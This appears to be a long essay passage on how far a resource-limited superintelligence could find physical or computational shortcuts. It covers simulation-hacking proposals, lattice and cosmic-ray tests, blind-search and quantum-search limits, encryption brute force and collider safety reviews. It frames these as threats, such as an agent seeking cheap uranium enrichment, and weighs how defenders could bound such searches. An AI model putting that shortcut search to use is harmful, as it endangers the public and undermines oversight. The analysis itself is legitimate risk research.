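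Yampolskiy recommends looking for glitches in our own world at the smallest scales. He thinks quantum effects such as entanglement and tunnelling feel like glitches, and hopes that someone, probably an AI, could combine enough of them into an attack or make them work on large objects. But these effects are strange only compared with everyday experience. They follow precise rules, which also forbid much of what a hacker would want, such as using entangled particles to send messages faster than light. An experimental result that contradicted quantum mechanics would be evidence of a glitch.

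Yampolskiy admits that nobody can currently read or change the program, if there is one. He lists things that have had no visible effect, including prayer, Bitcoin mining, the Large Hadron Collider and announcing that one no longer consents to being in a simulation. He accepts that some simulations may be impossible to escape, and that the simulators could have fixed a flaw and wiped everyone's memory of it. That last possibility makes his proposal very hard to test, because a failed search would look the same whether the flaws never existed or the simulators had removed them.

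### Where a simulator would save effort

If the simulator has limited resources, the search for flaws becomes narrower. The simulator would approximate wherever exact calculation takes a lot of computing power, and errors should be easiest to find there.

Fine detail is one such place. When physicists simulate the strong force on a grid of points, or lattice, the amount of computation grows roughly as L⁵/b⁶, where L is the width of the simulated region and b is the distance between neighbouring points. Halving b multiplies the computation by 64. A simulator trying to save computation would make the grid as coarse as it could, and only particles of very high energy, with their very short wavelengths, would reveal the gaps.

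Large entangled systems are another place to look for flaws, because the computing resources needed to describe them exactly on an ordinary computer grow exponentially with their size. A large quantum computer would be a good test, since people can easily check some of its answers, such as the factors of a big number. If such machines always failed above a certain size, and no known source of noise explained it, the failure would be an anomaly. Experiments with around a hundred quantum bits have so far agreed with quantum mechanics.

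In 2017 Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin found that a standard method on ordinary computers could not efficiently simulate certain quantum systems, and some news reports called this result proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom replies that the simulators could use quantum computers. He also expects them to fill in small or distant things only when somebody looks, as video games do. Errors might then appear wherever the program had to reconcile details it had generated separately, rather than at a fixed scale.

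### The lattice test

In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage worked out what we would see if the universe were simulated on a cubic lattice like the ones physicists use. They assumed that the simulators chose the method that needed the least computation, without the corrections that reduce errors from the lattice.

On a lattice, no wave can be shorter than about two grid spacings. Shorter wavelengths mean higher energies, so the spacing b sets a maximum energy per particle of roughly ħc/b. A cubic lattice also has preferred directions, because the distance between points is shorter along an edge of a cube than along its diagonal. In units where ħ and c equal 1, their equation for a massless particle such as a photon, with momentum k, gives approximately:

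E = k(1 − b²k²/12) along an edge

E = k(1 − b²k²/18) along the diagonal through the cube

In ordinary physics both energies would be exactly k.

Cosmic rays, particles that reach the Earth from space, provide the strictest test because they have the highest energies observed. Their numbers fall steeply above about 5 × 10^19 eV. The usual explanation is the GZK cutoff (after Greisen, Zatsepin and Kuzmin), above which protons lose energy by colliding with the faint microwave radiation that fills space. If the lattice caused the fall instead, the directions of the most energetic rays would show the symmetry of a cube. Beane and colleagues concluded that the lattice's maximum energy must be at least about 10^20 eV, which makes the spacing at most about 10^-27 m, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. They put the GZK cutoff at 6 × 10^20 eV, while *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026)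 gives the more usual 5 × 10^19 eV. Using the lower figure reduces the bound on the energy by only about half.

No one seems to have reported a cubic pattern. The Pierre Auger Observatory in Argentina has found that slightly more high-energy cosmic rays come from one side of the sky than from the other, but a cube looks the same from opposite sides, so a lattice wouldn't explain this. Magnetic fields make the test less reliable by bending the rays' paths. Many of the most energetic rays also seem to be heavy nuclei, which weakens the bound because their energy is divided among dozens of protons and neutrons.

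Beane and colleagues also considered whether a lattice could explain the gap at the time between the muon's measured and predicted magnetism. A lattice with a maximum energy of about 3.6 × 10^16 eV could have explained it, but their cosmic-ray bound already ruled out a lattice that coarse.

Finding no pattern rules out only a crude kind of simulation. Beane and colleagues accept that all but the earliest simulations would probably hide most effects of the grid. Bostrom adds that covering the whole observable universe with an evenly spaced grid would be absurdly wasteful for simulators who only had to convince the people inside.

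### Would a simulation take too much energy?

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza argues that a universe like ours could not simulate ours. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) starts from the Bekenstein bound on how much information a region can hold and the Landauer limit on the minimum energy per bit. For the Earth, the bound is about 10^75 bits. Even at the temperature of deep space, 2.7 K, the Landauer energy for that many bits is about 2.6 × 10^52 joules, as much as converting the mass of 140,000 Suns into energy. The simulator would have to use a similar amount again at every step. Simulating the whole observable universe would take more energy than the universe contains.

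Vazza then tries a coarser simulation of the Earth, with just enough resolution to reproduce the most energetic neutrinos that IceCube, a detector at the South Pole, has recorded after they passed through the planet. Storing the starting data now takes only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes. But the time steps have to be extremely short, so simulating one second would take geological ages, even on a black hole used as a computer.

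This last result is weaker than it looks. People inside a slow simulation wouldn't notice, because their thoughts would slow down with everything else. The Earth may also contain less information than the Bekenstein bound allows. It has about 10^50 atoms, and describing each one with a billion bits would take 10^59 bits, far fewer than the bound's 10^75. An exact quantum description could take far more on an ordinary computer, but a simulator might accept an approximate one. Vazza concedes that fewer bits might be enough, though he doubts the number could be many orders of magnitude smaller.

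His calculation also assumes that the outer world has the same physics as ours. When he randomly varied constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity, he found many combinations that would let the coarse simulation run on about the power of a nuclear reactor. If the outer world has entirely different laws, he says, science can't test the idea, just as a conscious Pac-Man couldn't discover gravity or a third dimension.

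Critics object more to what the calculation assumes is being simulated than to its arithmetic. Eliott Edge and Chad Brown (2026) published a commentary on it in the same journal, *Frontiers in Physics*. In an essay about their commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they point out that Bostrom proposed simulating people's experiences, not every particle in the Earth. Bostrom makes the same objection. Vazza answers that many people doing physics experiments need a consistent shared world, which soon requires a model of the planet that takes a lot of energy to run. Edge and Brown reply that he asserts this without showing it. Nobody has calculated how much energy consistency would take if the program filled in details only on demand, so the energy argument rules out a complete simulation run from a world like ours but not one that fills in details as needed.

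### Does undecidability rule out a simulation?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) call the simulation hypothesis "logically impossible". They start from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable if it is rich enough for arithmetic and a computer can list it. They treat a final theory of physics as such a set. They argue that if the universe makes all the truths of physics hold, it must contain something that no algorithm can produce, and that a simulation, being an algorithm, would leave that part out.

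In *Provability vs. Execution* (2025), a short paper written as a personal project, Evan Redden answers with the example of the Game of Life. No general method can decide, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down. A cheap computer can still run the game, because it only has to apply the rules to each cell to get the next step, without proving anything about the pattern's distant future.

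Redden's objection seems right. Undecidability would prevent a simulation only if computing the next moment from the current one required solving an undecidable problem, and there is no evidence that it does. Several of the physical examples Faizal and colleagues cite concern infinitely large systems, while a simulator would need to compute only a finite one. Their paper also relies on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths no computer can, but most logicians reject that argument.

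Their argument assumes that computers in the outer world can only run algorithms, though it doesn't depend on how much energy that world has. This is an odd assumption to make while arguing that our own universe contains something non-algorithmic. If physics here can go beyond algorithms, simulators elsewhere might have machines that do so too.

### From an anomaly to control

Even if astronomers found a cubic pattern in the cosmic rays, the lattice would have almost no effect on anything people handle. At the bound of 10^20 eV, the two formulas differ for visible light by about one part in 10^41. Beane and colleagues estimate that even a lattice a thousand times coarser would shift the energy levels of hydrogen by only about 10^-26 eV, while removing hydrogen's electron takes 13.6 eV. Nobody could enrich uranium with an effect that small. In a footnote, Beane and colleagues mention the possibility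 of "manipulating or controlling the simulation itself", but they suggest no way to do it.

An error caused by a lattice resembles a rounding error, which makes a program's results slightly wrong. The trick in *Super Mario World* worked only because the processor ran the player's numbers as instructions, and nobody has found anything like this in physics.

Some small anomalies could still be valuable. Quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that if a system starts in a combination of two states, each part evolves as it would alone. In 1998 Daniel Abrams and Seth Lloyd showed that certain departures from this rule would let a quantum computer solve NP-hard problems efficiently. That would be a shortcut, and an agent could look for it without believing that reality is a simulation. Steven Weinberg suggested in 1989 how the rule might fail, and physicists have since tested it very precisely and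 found no violation.

This example also shows why the hypothesis adds little to an ordinary search for new physics. If a procedure reliably produced an unexpected effect, physicists would describe it with a new law, and it would hardly matter to someone using the procedure whether that law came from a programmer's mistake. Existing experimental limits on unknown forces would also apply to the effect.

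The simulation hypothesis adds something new only if a flaw appears in one arbitrary arrangement of matter and nowhere else. Mario's trick is like this, since many of its steps fail if he is a single pixel out of place. Existing experiments can't exclude such a flaw, but they also don't indicate where it might be, and an agent trying arrangements blindly could test only a tiny fraction of them. If it succeeded, the simulators might restart the program from an earlier point or shut it down. Bostrom compares trying to hack the simulation to smashing two rocks together in the hope of a nuclear explosion, which has no chance of working and would be even more foolish to try if it could work.

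## The argument that limited resources narrow down where shortcuts can be

Blindly trying arrangements of matter would be a hopeless way to find flaws in a simulated universe, and little better for finding shortcuts in known physics. The argument from limited resources builds on this difficulty. If an agent could find and use only some of the shortcuts that physics permits, people might work out roughly which ones and search for those first.

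A search found no published statement of the whole argument, so this section assembles it from parts. Luuk (2026) comes closest, arguing in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that a more intelligent agent chooses better ideas to test but cannot speed up the physical tests. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) makes the related point that a superintelligence's energy technology would probably be one that people had at least considered.

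*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper, formalizes this starting point. It compares an agent with the best program its machine can run, not with ideal behaviour. A program that followed every line of play to the end would play perfect chess, but no computer could finish in time. The best program a machine can run is still hard to identify. An eight-megabyte PC has about 67 million bits of memory, so it could hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs.

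The argument says that a superintelligence can use a new shortcut only if the shortcut meets four conditions:

- It is findable within the agent's search budget, the number of candidate ideas it can examine with the computation, energy, experiments and time it has.
- It is testable with the agent's instruments.
- It is executable under accessible conditions, meaning energies, temperatures, precisions and materials that an agent on Earth could produce.
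- It is still open, because people haven't already found it and observation hasn't ruled it out.

### What each condition excludes

A shortcut has to be findable, which excludes designs that would work but that no clues would lead a searcher to. An example would be one exact arrangement of several hundred parts that does nothing if any part is wrong.

Requiring shortcuts to be testable rules out those that the agent couldn't confirm in time to use, such as a treatment whose benefit appears after forty years. The requirement hardly affects algorithms, because a computer can run them immediately. An agent also wouldn't always have to test a whole shortcut before using it. Physicists trusted the design of the Hiroshima bomb enough to skip a full test, because they had measured the properties of uranium and tested the parts. An agent could also take the risk of using a shortcut without knowing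 whether it would work.

A shortcut must be executable, which rules out anything the agent can't build. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one with finite space and energy can make every logically possible arrangement of matter, and that making even the feasible ones takes time. But judgments about what can be built often depend on assumed limits. By a common estimate, making a gram of antimatter with present accelerators would take more than a century of the world's energy use, whereas conservation of energy requires only about as much as a two-gigawatt power station produces in a day.

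Requiring a shortcut to be open excludes anything people can already do, which may be dangerous but isn't new. It also excludes the strong unknown forces that Carroll's argument rules out, and processes that nature would already have set off. Outsiders can't always tell what is open, because some discoveries are secret. In 1973, Clifford Cocks worked out a form of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, several years before academics published the same method.

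The four conditions overlap, so multiplying their separate probabilities would be a mistake. For example, environments that are hard to produce are usually also hard to run tests in, so a shortcut that fails one condition will often fail another.

### How far blind search can reach

Suppose that a fraction p of all candidate designs work, and that the failures give no hint of where the successes are. A searcher then needs about 1/p trials on average. If p = 2^-k, that is 2^k trials, and k is the number of unguided yes-or-no choices the searcher has to get right. A budget of N trials therefore reaches

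k = log₂ N

choices. Multiplying the budget by 10^12 adds log₂(10^12), or about 40.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available to AI grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly growth of 1.5 times in hardware performance per dollar, 2.5 times in spending and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, then round down. At that rate, blind search gets 3.3 choices further each year, or 33 in a decade.

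People can easily overestimate k, because it depends on how rare the working designs are, not on how many designs there are. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak searched about 6 × 10^12 proteins, each containing a random chain of 80 amino acids, for any that would bind to ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Roughly one in 10^11 did, so k was about 37. If only one of the roughly 10^104 possible chains had worked, k would have been about 346.

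Bitcoin mining is a blind search. Miners keep changing a number in a block of data and running the block through a scrambling function until the output falls below a target. This took about 2^32 trials per block in 2009 and about 2^79 by late 2025, so around 10^14 times more computing power let miners search through only 47 more yes-or-no choices. A way to avoid the trials would be worth a fortune, yet the best-known trick, which reuses part of the calculation from one trial to the next, saves only about 20 per cent of the work.

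The table shows how many unguided choices different budgets would cover. The last two rows use Davidson and colleagues' figures for today's chips and for the Landauer limit, with an assumed million operations per trial.

| Search | Trials | Unguided choices |
|---|---|---|
| Ginkgo's robots testing mixtures that GPT-5 designed | 3.6 × 10^4 | 15 |
| Keefe and Szostak's random proteins | 6 × 10^12 | 42 |
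| A one-gigawatt data centre for a year | 3 × 10^23 | 78 |
| The Sun's whole output for a year, at the Landauer limit | 4 × 10^47 | 158 |

In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann made a similar calculation for a computer with the mass of the Earth. If it ran for the age of the Earth, it could process about 10^93 bits, enough to check every combination of about 308 yes-or-no choices.

These budgets assume that every trial gives a reliable answer. Suppose the data centre checks its 3 × 10^23 designs with a simulation that wrongly approves one design in a billion. That would produce 3 × 10^14 false leads, which robots testing 36,000 mixtures at a time could never work through. In a search for a physical shortcut, the accuracy of the simulation can matter more than the amount of computing power.

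### What a quantum computer adds

A quantum computer can search faster than an ordinary one, but by much less than people often suppose. If one of 2^k boxes holds a prize, an ordinary computer that looks in q of them finds it with probability q/2^k. A quantum computer can look in all the boxes in superposition, but if it then measures the result, it gets a random box.

Lov Grover found a better method in 1996. A quantum state gives each box an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of getting that box when somebody measures. Each look in Grover's method reverses the sign of the prize box's amplitude, and a further step turns the difference in sign into a difference in size. The prize box's amplitude grows by about 2/√(2^k) with each look. The probability of success after q looks is therefore about 4q²/2^k while that is small, and it gets close to one after about 2^(k/2) looks.

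Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996), in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, proved that no quantum method can gain more than this quadratic factor if it can learn about the boxes only by looking inside them. With a budget of 2^40 looks, a quantum search can therefore handle about 80 choices, compared with 40 for an ordinary search. This doubling is the best case because it requires the looks to happen one after another, and sharing the search among 100 quantum computers makes it only ten times faster.

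The proof does not cover problems with structure that an algorithm can use. For example, Peter Shor's quantum method for factoring numbers is vastly faster than any known ordinary method because it exploits a repeating pattern in the arithmetic. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026) reports that in three decades, researchers have found very large quantum speed-ups only in problems with such global structure.

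Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture that would explain why. It implies that, for most inputs, an ordinary computer can closely estimate any quantum algorithm's output with at most polynomially more looks at the input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) presents a proof that copies of an unreleased Anthropic model produced and the Lean proof-checking program verified. The result is about the number of looks, not total computing time, so it leaves room for other quantum advantages. But it further reduces the chance that a quantum computer could make an unguided search feasible.

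### Trying every key

The energy needed to find an encryption key by blind search rises quickly with the key's length. A 128-bit key has 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible values. If each trial erases a single bit at room temperature, the Landauer limit sets the minimum energy for trying them all at about 10^18 joules, which the world uses in less than a day. Trying every 256-bit key would take at least 3.3 × 10^56 joules, which is the Sun's output over about 3 × 10^22 years, or some two trillion times the age of the universe.

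The smaller figure understates the strength of 128-bit keys, because testing a key takes thousands of operations and real chips use far more energy than the limit. At the Bitcoin network's rate of about 10^21 trials a second, trying every key would take about 11 billion years.

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) notes that the larger figure would not limit a reversible computer. Such a machine would still have to carry out the steps, however, and even Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at more than 10^50 operations a second, would need about 7 × 10^18 years to perform 2^256 operations.

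Codebreakers can still read encrypted messages because they seldom have to try every key. In the Second World War, the German army's Enigma machine had about 1.6 × 10^20 possible settings, equivalent to 67 unguided choices. Most of that number came from a plugboard that swapped letters in pairs. British codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message was likely to contain, then used machines to rule out plugboard settings that led to contradictions with it. That left about a million rotor positions to try, equivalent to 20 unguided choices.

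Attackers can also avoid the mathematics. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the US National Security Agency used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The agency intercepted computers in the post to add hidden hardware, tapped the cables between data centres and got a weakened random-number generator into commonly used software. The essay concludes that the difficulty of the underlying mathematical problem is often among the least important factors in a system's security.

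### Hard problems with hidden structure

We may not know how much structure a problem has. In 2000, *Theory of quantum computation* reported a widespread belief that NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems whose answers are easy to check) are hard because solving them is essentially a search with no structure to exploit. In one such problem, 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether n switches can be set so that every rule in a list holds, where each rule involves only three switches.

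Trying every setting of n switches takes 2^n steps, or about 10^30 for a hundred switches. Even before 2026, the best proven methods took roughly 1.31^n steps, or about 5 × 10^11 for a hundred switches, which is about as many as trying every setting of 39 switches. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, better methods can lower the base of this exponential growth but can't eliminate the growth.

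In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model found a method whose running time grows more slowly than any exponential but faster than any polynomial. OpenAI checked the proof in Lean, and a group including two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis agreed to examine it. According to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*, Anthropic said within hours that its model had reached a nearly identical proof on the same day.

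Nobody had independently verified either proof by the end of that month. The method needs so much computing power that it has little practical use for now, and NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* says it doesn't directly break existing encryption. But if the proofs hold up, hundreds of research papers relied on a limit that had only been assumed. The calculation for blind search would still be correct, but fewer problems would require it than experts thought.

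### Steps that show progress

A searcher can find a very complicated design if partial success is visible. Suppose a design involves 100 yes-or-no choices. If nothing works until all of them are right, finding the design takes about 10^30 trials. If each correct choice produces a measurable improvement, finding it takes at most 100 trials.

Most real searches are somewhere in between. If improvement becomes visible only after every m correct choices, finding a design with k choices takes about

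(k/m) × 2^m

trials. With k = 100 and m = 20, that is about five million. With m = 50 it is about 2 × 10^15. The cost depends far more on the widest gap between visible improvements than on the total length of the path.

Evolution works this way, since each small change survives only if the organism carrying it does. *10 quick takes about AGI* observes that evolution found methods of abstract reasoning without understanding them. Gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many small corrections, has since found weaker versions of these methods in networks trained only to predict text. No one could have found the billions of numbers in such a network by guessing.

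A searcher with limited resources can therefore find a shortcut only if it is simple to describe given present knowledge, which leaves few candidates to check, or if it can be reached in steps that are each small enough for those resources. The searcher cannot find a shortcut that takes a long description and is useless until complete, however valuable it would be.

### Better judgement about what to try

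The most serious weakness in this argument is its assumption that the choices are unguided. An agent that gets no feedback until it has made all 100 choices needs about 10^30 attempts if it tosses a coin for each one. If it makes each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time, it needs about 38,000 attempts, and at 99 per cent it needs about three. No foreseeable increase in computing power would help as much as that improvement in judgement.

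Existing minds already rely on judgement rather than blind search. *Complexity no Bar to AI* puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and a cat's at 760 million, a ratio of 113. If invention were blind search and brainpower grew in proportion to neuron count, humans would get only about seven choices further than cats.

Luuk tries to put a limit on the gain from judgement. In his model, an agent picks the most productive idea available with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the ideas are productive, its chance of picking a productive one is

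β + (1 − β)r.

An agent with β = 1 therefore finds the next productive idea at most ten times as fast as one with β = 0.1, however rare such ideas are. In the simulations, an agent with β = 0.9 finished up to 8.9 times as fast as one with β = 0.1, just under the maximum of nine. Even an agent that chose perfectly took 902 units of time when each test lasted 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each test lasted one unit.

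But the ceiling of ten follows from assuming that the weaker agent already recognises the best idea one time in ten. If β is zero for the weaker agent, a perfect chooser is faster by a factor of 1/r, which has no upper limit. This comparison is more relevant to shortcuts that no human would think of. Luuk's limit is reasonable for a field that people partly understand, but we can learn little from it about the exotic cases that people disagree about most.

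However, judgement has to come from evidence, as in the earlier example of the password. AlphaFold showed that people had missed a great deal in the evidence they already had about protein shapes. There is no general way to measure how much people have missed in their existing evidence, so nobody can say how many of a shortcut's choices a superintelligence would still have to make without guidance.

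### Resources that grow

A superintelligence could acquire more resources than it started with. The forum post *What are the limits of superintelligence?* notes that someone has to build and plug in extra computers before an AI can use them. A reader replied that the post had shown that limits exist, but not that progress would be slow.

Growth helps blind search only a little. Going from one data centre to using the Sun's whole power output at the Landauer limit adds only about 80 choices. Growth matters more for the other conditions. An agent that gains money or political power can build laboratories, buy rare materials and run tests that it couldn't run before. It can also build better instruments. These may reveal small improvements that earlier instruments could not detect, dividing a wide gap into several narrow ones.

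Small advantages can also add up. *Complexity no Bar to AI* calculates that a leading chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent on average against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, an agent might use many modest inventions to earn the resources for a larger one.

The argument is therefore strongest for a superintelligence at an early stage, when it has only the computers, money and laboratories that people have given it. Shortcuts also matter most to defenders at this stage, because an agent that already controlled a large share of the world's industry could enrich uranium without one.

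### Simple in whose terms?

How simple a shortcut is to state depends on the concepts the searcher has. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, an encryption method that the US government was considering as a standard. The designers had intended its smallest version to be about as hard to break as a 128-bit key, but the attack broke it in about an hour on a single processor core, using a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had proved in 1997. The attack was fairly short to describe to someone who knew the theorem and saw how it applied, yet other experts had studied the method for about a decade without finding it.

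The problem has a precise version in the theory of AIXI, an ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper limit of intelligence, although no computer could run it. AIXI considers every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of about 2^-L, so it favours simple hypotheses. A program's length depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters with unlimited data. In a blind search, however, each extra bit doubles the work, so a language that needs 50 more bits makes the search about 10^15 times longer.

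A superintelligence with better concepts could therefore find simple what people find hopelessly complicated, and people who searched only among ideas that look simple to them would miss those shortcuts. But the superintelligence would first have to find the concepts, and useful concepts usually explain things already known before they lead to a shortcut. Physicists accepted that atoms have nuclei because this explained the results of earlier experiments, long before anyone tried to build an atomic bomb. New concepts are often signs of progress, and people can learn many of them once somebody has written them down.

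### How much of the argument survives

The argument still excludes two large groups of shortcuts. The first is designs that need more than about 80 correct choices with no evidence to guide them, or about 160 for an agent that uses the Sun's whole output to compute at the Landauer limit. Superhuman intelligence would not help find these designs, since by definition there is no evidence for it to use. The second is effects that need energies or materials the agent couldn't obtain.

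The argument is much less successful at showing where the remaining shortcuts are. Genewein and colleagues list similar limits on superintelligence, from the speed of light to the time experiments take, but admit that these don't easily settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, "cure" ageing or restore the climate.

People can most easily describe where shortcuts could be when they have a nearly complete list of the possibilities, as they do for large sources of energy on Earth. About 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet, about 47 terawatts of heat flow out of its interior, and the tides supply about 4. Nuclear fuels add a large store, which physicists can also estimate. A major source that nobody has considered is therefore unlikely. People have no such list for algorithms, materials or organisms.

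With limited resources, a superintelligence would probably find most of the shortcuts within its reach in fields where each trial takes few resources and small improvements are easy to measure. Software and mathematics fit this description best. Molecular biology also fits well, because one test tube can hold trillions of variants. Faster-than-light signaling fits badly, because no one has ever measured even a slight improvement to build on. A cheap way to enrich uranium is harder to rule out. Instruments can detect a very small change in the proportion of uranium-235, so a searcher could start with a process that barely works and improve it step by step.

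## What nature has already tried

If there is an easy way to start a runaway process in ordinary matter, it may already have occurred naturally, because matter has been through an enormous range of conditions in 13.8 billion years. Where the same conditions have occurred very often without dramatic results, people have good reason to stop looking for a dangerous shortcut there. Physicists have used this kind of evidence most carefully to decide whether particle colliders are safe.

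### Cosmic rays as collider experiments

In 1999 the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was about to open at Brookhaven, and some people feared that smashing gold nuclei together might destroy the Earth. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three ways this could happen. A collision might make a tiny black hole that swallowed the matter around it. It might make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter rich in strange quarks (heavier relatives of the quarks in ordinary nuclei), which could turn the nuclei it touched into more strange matter. Or it might push empty space into a state of lower energy. Physicists can't rule out that such a state exists, and a bubble of it would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

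All three would require a lot of energy in a very small volume. A batter hitting a baseball delivers far more energy than two colliding gold nuclei do, but that energy is spread over the whole ball. Cosmic rays concentrate energy as a collider does. Jaffe and colleagues cite a 1983 estimate by Piet Hut and Martin Rees that about 10^47 comparable collisions have happened close enough, and long enough ago, for us to have felt the effects. RHIC's experimenters expected to produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions. On this evidence alone, the chance that RHIC would make the vacuum decay was at most about 2 × 10^-36.

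A cosmic ray needs much more energy than a collider beam to produce an equally violent collision. When a fast proton hits a stationary one, the debris has to carry the momentum forward, so most of the energy goes into motion. The energy left for making new particles is about

√(2Emc²)

where E is the cosmic ray's energy and mc² is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass, about 9.4 × 10^8 eV. In the LHC, two equal beams meet head-on, so their momenta cancel and all the energy is available. The LHC has reached 13.6 TeV (a TeV is 10^12 eV), and a cosmic ray needs about 10^17 eV to match that.

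Some cosmic rays have had far more energy. In *Detection of a Cosmic Ray*, Bird, Corbató and colleagues report one that the Fly's Eye detector in Utah measured at about 3.2 × 10^20 eV, the energy of a well-served tennis ball. If a proton with 3 × 10^20 eV struck another proton at rest, about 750 TeV would be available, 55 times the LHC's collision energy. If the particle was an iron nucleus, its 56 protons and neutrons shared the energy, and each would have collided at about 100 TeV, still well above the LHC.

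Ellis, Giudice and colleagues estimate in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that about 250,000 cosmic rays of at least 10^17 eV, enough to match the energy of an LHC collision, strike the Earth every second. More than 3 × 10^22 have struck it since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors was expected to record about 10^17 collisions in its lifetime. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the LHC's whole programme about 100,000 times on the Earth and about a billion times on the Sun.

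These numbers also rule out one useful shortcut. The magnetic monopoles described earlier, which might make protons decay, are far too heavy to produce. If a lighter kind existed that the LHC could produce, cosmic rays would already have made many of them, and the Earth would have stopped them. Any that made protons decay would have been consuming the Earth ever since. The Earth has survived, so Ellis and colleagues conclude that such monopoles can't make protons decay at an appreciable rate.

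### Why the safety reviews needed dense stars

The debris from a cosmic-ray collision moves very fast, while some of the debris from a collider moves slowly. A 14 TeV black hole made by a cosmic ray would travel at almost the speed of light and might pass through the Earth harmlessly. One made at the LHC might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to trap it.

This difference became important because the case for safety had changed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists' 1999 assurances about black holes turned out to be substantially mistaken. Under newer theories with extra dimensions of space, the LHC could make tiny ones. CERN replied in a 2003 report that they would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists accept but nobody has observed in a real black hole.

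In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano therefore asked what would happen if the holes did not evaporate. An electrically charged hole would lose energy to the matter it passed through. The Earth would stop charged holes with masses up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop much heavier ones, so the survival of both is good evidence that charged holes are harmless. But a neutral hole would interact only about once while passing through the Earth, and even the Sun couldn't stop it.

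A white dwarf is the remnant of a dead star, often with about the mass of the Sun packed into a ball the size of the Earth. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) give the amount of matter along the diameter of a heavy white dwarf as 3.8 × 10^16 grams per square centimetre, about five million times as much as along the Earth's.

Giddings and Mangano then compared how fast a trapped hole would grow in each place. If space and time have eight or more dimensions in total, gravity returns to its ordinary weakness while the hole is still smaller than an atom, and the hole would take about 100 billion years to threaten the Earth. With six dimensions, it might take only tens of thousands of years. But in that case, similar holes made by cosmic rays would have quickly destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see. One of these, WD1236-495,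 has 1.1 times the Sun's mass and is at least a billion years old. Its magnetic field is weak enough for energetic cosmic rays to reach its surface.

Strangelets caused a similar difficulty, because a fast one might break up before it could convert other matter. Jaffe and colleagues estimate that the Moon has survived about 10^28 collisions between cosmic-ray iron nuclei and iron in its surface, though mostly at less than RHIC's energy. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined how RHIC could still produce a dangerous strangelet despite such evidence. For example, if only gold or similarly heavy nuclei could make one, the iron collisions would not show that RHIC was safe. These heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and Jaffe and colleagues knew of no direct measurements of them at RHIC's energies.

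Someone determined to find a loophole can always add another assumption. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* gives the example of strange matter that is stable only in lumps lighter than the Earth, in which case every star could have a strange core without astronomers noticing. Such assumptions seem contrived, and Jaffe and colleagues rested their case mainly on theory for that reason. Still, natural collisions are good evidence only to the extent that they resemble the ones we produce.

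Cosmic rays are also a weaker guide to more powerful colliders, because rays with enough energy are much rarer. Matching a proposed 100 TeV collider would take a cosmic-ray proton of about 5 × 10^18 eV, 50 times the energy needed to match the LHC. Sokolov and Pshirkov had to repeat the analysis for this collider, and they could exclude stable charged black holes.

### Survivors and the selection effect

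The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If a catastrophe had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to discuss it, so people were bound to find that their planet had survived, however dangerous the universe is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but we can't expect to find traces of a past one that would have prevented our existence.

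*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes an extreme possibility in which vacuum decay sterilises a typical region of space every 10,000 years and we live in an extraordinarily lucky one. We could not rule this out from our own history.

Their solution is to look at things whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers know of many stars more than 10 billion years old. The white dwarfs in the LHC argument mostly avoid the problem too, because people would still have been here to see it if one had collapsed.

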